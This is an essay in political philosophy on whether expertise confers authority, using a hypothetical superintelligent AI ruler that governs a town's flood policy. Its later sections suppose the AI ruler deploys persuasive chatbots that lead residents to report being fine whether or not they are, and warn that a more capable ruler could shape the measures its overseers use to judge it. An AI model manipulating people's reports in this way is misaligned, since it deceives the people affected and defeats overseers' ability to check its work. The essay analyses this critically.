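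Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that knowing better than others doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule them. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", and his reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than the patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, and Estlund argues that expertise can't take the place of that consent without a further principle connecting knowledge to the right to rule.

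The simplest principle would be that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. Estlund tested it in a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound. If Catholics were right about what the laws should be, this principle would entitle them to rule everyone else, which Estlund thinks would still be illegitimate. He holds that expertise justifies power only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including people whose views are mistaken but not those who are crazy or vicious. Caplan replied, in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought Estlund's condition came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

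Caplan is right that much depends on who counts as reasonable, which Estlund leaves partly open. A superintelligent ruler might also satisfy the condition on some subjects. If its flood forecasts had come true for thirty years, it would hardly be reasonable to deny that it understood floods. But the resident can accept the forecast and still object, because a record of accurate forecasts doesn't settle how much danger a family workshop is worth.

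Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters as well as their fairness. If only fairness mattered, a town could settle everything by tossing coins, which would give all its citizens equal influence. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to get things right. On this view objections are also valuable as evidence, but an objection has standing even when the authorities learn nothing new from it.

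Estlund weakens the resident's position in one respect. If someone selfishly refuses to lend her car, her refusal still counts and nobody may take it. But Estlund thinks authority, the power to put people under obligations, works differently. Suppose a friend who has helped you a great deal asks you to help clean out a garage under his direction, and it would be wrong to say no. Under what Estlund calls normative consent, you then have to follow his directions even if you never agreed to.

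By the same reasoning, if it would be wrong for the resident to reject the ruler's authority over flood safety, she might have a duty to leave when the ruler told her to, whatever she said. But normative consent wouldn't allow the ruler to carry her out of the house, because it creates obligations without permitting force.

*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* rejects this way of establishing political authority. It adds that, if this approach did work, it would favour giving more power to those who know more, since they would be better at solving the problems that make refusal wrong. That would help the ruler, unless Estlund's condition about reasonable people ruled it out.

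In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks what would remain of the case for democracy if an AI could govern much better than people do. The imaginary "algocrat" has read everything ever digitised and knows what citizens prefer, but follows its own judgement about justice and the common good. Anyone who values democracy only for its results would have to accept such a ruler, and might have a duty to install it.

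Other philosophers value democracy because unequal power turns some people into the social inferiors of others. Lechterman doubts that this rules out the algocrat, because an algocrat wouldn't live among people or enjoy privileges at their expense. Another argument is that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making. Lechterman takes this seriously but suspects that many would put up with the alienation in return for much less injustice. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

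If Lechterman's challenge succeeds, people may lose their vote on drainage and taxes, but it doesn't follow that they should also lose the right to refuse to leave their own homes. A ruler could have the power to decide on drainage and taxes without the power to make people move. Cases are harder when one person's refusal endangers others, for instance if the ruler can't raise the flood wall while the workshop is standing.

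Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government rest on the unstated assumption that rulers and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds. Requiring rulers to justify their decisions works only if citizens can follow the justifications, and judging an authority by its record works only if they can tell a good record from a bad one. Legislators can oversee a central bank because they can see whether it has met its inflation target, question its head and appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost argues that they would all weaken together under a ruler far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge the ruler's performance for themselves.

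This is a good reason not to rely on residents' objections as a check on everything the ruler does, since residents may have nothing useful to say about its plans for the whole river basin. But the resident doesn't need a mind like the ruler's to say that her back hurts or that she intends to keep the workshop, just as Aristotle's guest can judge the feast without knowing how to cook it. Rost also warns that a superior ruler could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge it, and what the residents say about their lives is one of those measures.

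### When the ruler shapes the answers

In the earlier example, the move harms 300 of the 1,000 residents, and someone who says she is fine has only about a 5% chance of being harmed. Suppose the ruler now gives every household a friendly chatbot, and the chatbots persuade 80% of residents to say they are fine whether or not they are. Complaints fall from 340 to 68, and 932 people say they are fine. But the move harms 246 of those people, or about 26%, which is close to the 30% the ruler would have assumed without asking anyone.

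If the chatbots persuaded everyone, the figure would be exactly 30%. A report is not evidence if people are equally likely to give it whether or not it is true.

The remaining complaints are as reliable as before, since 54 of the 68 people who complain are right, the same 79%. This assumes that the chatbots are as persuasive with harmed residents as with unharmed ones. If so, the ruler would be wrong to take the fall in complaints as a sign that people are doing better, or to dismiss the remaining objectors as cranks because nearly everyone else is content.

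Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions in conversation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

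In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing them how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

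So the ruler may not need its detailed knowledge of the resident to change her mind. Giving everyone many plausible claims might work nearly as well. These experiments used older models, so a current one could probably persuade more people. But the experiments measured political opinions, and it should be much harder to talk someone out of reporting a bad backache than out of a view about taxes. Satisfaction is probably somewhere in between, because people have to weigh many things to judge it, and a chatbot can influence which of them come to mind.

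Influencing the resident doesn't always make her answer worse evidence. Telling her about the wet plaster, for example, makes her answer about the rooms more informative. A conversation might also reassure her so well that she really does feel better, and then her report that she is content is true. Her answer becomes worse evidence when it depends less on how she is and more on what the ruler has told her.

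The ruler could measure its own influence by keeping the chatbots away from 100 randomly chosen residents. If 34 of them complained, compared with about 7 in every 100 other residents, it would know that the chatbots had reduced complaints. It would still have to find out whether the chatbots had also reduced the harm, for example by examining some of the people who said they were fine.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) proposes that personal AI advisers should reason with people instead of deciding for them, partly to protect them from "value hijacking". This is better than giving orders, but the models in these experiments also changed people's minds by reasoning with them. The residents' answers would be more trustworthy if they first talked to each other and to people the ruler doesn't control. The ruler would have good reason to arrange this if it wanted to know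 how they were, and to prevent it if it only wanted them to say they were content.
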